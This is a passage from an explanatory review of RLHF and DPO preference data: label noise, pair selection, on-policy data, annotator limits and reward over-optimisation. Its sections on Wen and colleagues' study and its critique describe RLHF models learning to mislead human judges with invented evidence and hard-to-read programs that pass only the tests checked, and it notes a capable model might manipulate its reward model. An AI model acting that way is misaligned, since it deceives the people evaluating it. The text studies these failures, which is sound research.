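Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality improved the results when errors were concentrated among close pairs, even though a good threshold removed over half the data. It didn't help against purely random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. The filter also relied on the true scores, which a developer doesn't have. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse.

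### Why reward models seem more robust

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

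Accuracy also depends only on which answer gets the higher score, not on how much higher it is. Shen and colleagues found that the gaps between scores shrank as they flipped more labels, which is what the formula for random flips implies.

RLHF uses the size of these gaps. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the language model changes in the right direction but not as far. A developer could compensate by lowering β if all gaps shrank by the same proportion, but large ones shrink more. With 20% of the labels flipped, even a unanimous preference appears in the data as 80%, a gap of only 1.4. The reward model then has trouble telling a much better answer from a slightly better one.

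A newer paper, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, also found that accuracy can hide this kind of damage. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. When they flipped 10% or 30% of these labels, the model became worse at ordering preferences by strength, but its accuracy at picking the better answer hardly changed. They did not flip the labels that recorded which answer was better, so the stable accuracy is less surprising than in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

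Tests with artificial errors still mostly flip labels at random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, swaps the two answers in each training pair with a fixed probability. Evidence about the errors already in the data is less consistent. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, and got better results from DPO. Yeh and Li flipped labels on a similar basis and got worse results.

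### What more data repairs

More comparisons reduce the damage from random errors, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using prompts from Arena and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers from a language model. They then used the 70-billion-parameter model to score how much better the picks were than an average answer.

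The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm 99.0%, and a straight line 57%. The same slow growth appeared when the researchers generated labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The curve then fit less closely, perhaps because the noise takes more data to average out.

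Collecting new comparisons improves a reward model more than training it again on the same ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that training a reward model four times on the same data was no better than training it once, while four times as much data helped substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tested were barely better than chance.

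When errors are systematic, more data can even make the result less accurate. In the earlier example, a bias towards length leaves the better answer with 48% of the votes. That answer would still be ahead by luck about three times in ten after 100 judgements, but almost never after 10,000.

Extra comparisons may also cover the wrong things. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset often did not improve a reward model's score on RewardBench and sometimes lowered it. In one case, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

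### Close pairs and clear pairs

A correct label provides little information if the two answers are almost the same. Shen and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the answers in each pair were, and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models on the less similar pairs or on a random sample of the same size. The less similar pairs often helped the smallest reward model, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to how informative a pair is, since a single digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

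Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead selected pairs by the difference in quality. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score both answers in every pair, and kept only the pairs with the largest gaps between scores. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it for RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the chosen answers in the dataset. The last row is for DPO.

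| Model and method | All pairs | Random sample | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept for largest gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The researchers tried several sample sizes and reported the best one for each method, which exaggerates the advantage over the full dataset. Random samples were also reported at their best size, and the samples with the largest gaps still beat them by 6 to 11 points. With about 500 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of three to four points.

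A single label for a close pair depends largely on chance. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring an evenly split preference to within ten percentage points would take 97 judgements of the same pair. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, it agreed with the original labels on 83%, but in the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed on less than half.

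The new reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as one trained on all the data, but their predictions were more confident, with larger gaps between the rewards of the two responses. Larger gaps have the same effect as a smaller KL penalty β, so some of the improvement in RLHF may come from letting the language model move further from the reference model. Lowering β directly would be a simpler way to get that part of the benefit.

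Discarding close pairs also has drawbacks. Results got worse when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the data, probably because the model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs. A model that already writes good answers needs to learn from fine distinctions, and some pairs are close only because groups of annotators want different things.

### Does the chosen answer matter most?

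*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters most in DPO. Improving the chosen answers consistently improved performance, while varying the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. Performance also improved when both chosen and rejected answers were better but the difference in quality between them stayed the same.

Their explanation starts from the mix of answers that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

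reference probability × (share among chosen / share among rejected)^(1/β).

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are excellent, 50% adequate and 40% poor, and the rejected answers have the same mix. The chosen answers are 30% excellent, 50% adequate and 20% poor. With β at 1, the trained model reproduces the mix of the chosen answers. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the ratio of chosen to rejected answers in each category, and 60% of the trained model's answers are then excellent.

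Pan, Cai and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones. The example shows that a model can still do better than the average chosen answer, because DPO favours the kinds of answer that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. But the paper proves that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in a comparison. This doesn't hold exactly for a real language model, because training on one answer also affects similar ones, but an answer unlike anything in the data will get little benefit.

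Rejected answers still matter, because if they are as good as the chosen ones, the ratios are all close to 1 and the model learns nothing. They may matter more in RLHF, where the reward model also has to recognise the bad answers that the language model produces during training.

### Answers the model no longer writes

On-policy data addresses a similar gap in coverage. If most pairs contrast a sensible answer with a confused one, a reward model learns to detect confusion. That helps little with a newer language model whose answers are all sensible but differ in accuracy. The newer model's answers may also contain patterns that were absent from the older ones, so no annotator has judged them.

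Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for RLHF. Their benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four, mostly for prompts from real users. The scores were a good guide to how well a reward model could pick the best of several finished answers. But RLHF results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even if the reward model scored high.

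Lambert, one of the paper's authors, cites the result about lineages as evidence for on-policy data. It is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the model from which developers build the reward model, while "on-policy" refers to which model wrote the compared answers. Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented", and points out that Anthropic and Meta both collected data in several rounds for early versions of their models. But Pan, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which too much on-policy data made DPO unstable.

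### What annotators can check

Collecting the right pairs doesn't help if annotators can't tell which answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from such annotators' judgements. They trained models with RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct.

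The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers to questions had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten students with Python experience who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the change in how often people approved of the answers, and the share of wrong answers they accepted before and after RLHF.

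| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

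Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After RLHF, the models produced more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong choices. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of them but failed the student's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

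As with other shared errors, hiring more annotators wouldn't help if they all had the same three minutes.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the question task was nearly impossible to learn. The software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

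They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. With the reward model trained on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

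In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real annotators don't have time to check long texts. But the people in their study could see the passage, so the reward model had less information than the annotators it was meant to represent. The question task is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It shows what a model can learn when the reward model has no access to the evidence, and the repeated experiment shows how much can change when the passage is included.

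The result for programs is stronger. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the evaluation by people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and question only how strong the effect is in standard RLHF with paid annotators.

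### Ways to help annotators

Giving annotators more time is the simplest remedy. Three to five people working without a time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so people could judge this task if they were paid to read the passage properly. Experts can check things that other annotators can't, but they also need time, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable people would have been harder to mislead.

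Tools reduce annotators' work. In the SynPref-40M project, annotators improved the reward model much more when they used search engines and chatbots than when they only read the answers. A model can also criticise an answer, write test cases, split the task into smaller parts, or debate another model in front of the annotator. According to Wen and colleagues, most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. An assistant that shares the trained model's blind spots would make annotators more confident without making them more accurate.

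For some tasks, developers can label preference data automatically instead of relying on human judgement. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with this instruction and one without it, then label the first "chosen" and the second "rejected". In mathematics, a correct solution can be labelled "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected".

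Automatic checks can be more reliable than a learned score. A short program can check whether an answer follows each of the precise instructions in one part of RewardBench 2, but the best reward model in the paper found the right answer there only 66% of the time in 2025. However, a check covers only what someone thought to include, and there is no test suite for tactful advice or a good short story. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward for programs was an automatic check, and the models learned to pass two simple tests instead of solving the problem.

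### Pressing hard on a learned score

Over-optimisation can make a model worse even when every label is correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to define the true quality of an answer. It always labelled the better answer "chosen". They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell.

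They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, the measure that the penalty in RLHF is based on. If d is the square root of this distance, the gain in true quality was close to

d × (G − H × d) when the reward model picked the best of n answers, and

d × (G − H × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

G measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and H measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose G is 0.8, H is 0.2, and the reward model picks the best of n answers. The gain peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 but lowers the gain to 0.6.

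High learned scores are too optimistic, partly because they can come from lucky errors as well as good answers. If the learned score is the true quality plus an independent random error with a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of an answer's lead over the mean is real on average. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean is then about 2.4 points better than the mean. True quality still rises with the learned score on average.

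The fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the data. If the reward model has learned to favour length, for example, optimisation produces answers longer than any the annotators judged, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that a more capable model might manipulate its reward model deliberately. Their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, so their curves may be too optimistic for current models.

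### How to delay the peak

More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the peak in these experiments. A larger language model started higher and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't give better answers at the same distance, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh data should help more, because annotators can then judge the unusual answers that the last round of training produced. If G and H stay the same and the distances add up, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds H × d × ln k to the gain. Each extra round adds less, so going from one round to four adds only twice as much as going from one to two. The researchers did not test this result, which is calculated from the fitted curve. It also assumes that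 annotators can recognise what has gone wrong.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

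Aouad and colleagues connect the safe amount of optimisation to the size of the dataset. They prove that, if true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gain can be no larger than

s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With p at 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. Optimising further than the data supports can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

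In practice, K should grow with the logarithm of M. For a reward model that picks the best of n answers, K is approximately ln n − 1, so ten times as much data justifies choosing from roughly three to ten times as many answers. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which is a considerable simplification. The experiments fit the predicted curve well, but they used a reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a language model.

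The peak is also much harder to find outside such experiments. Researchers can see when true quality starts to fall because a reward model defines it. A developer has to ask people, and if those people share the errors that the developer's reward model learned from annotators, their approval can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.
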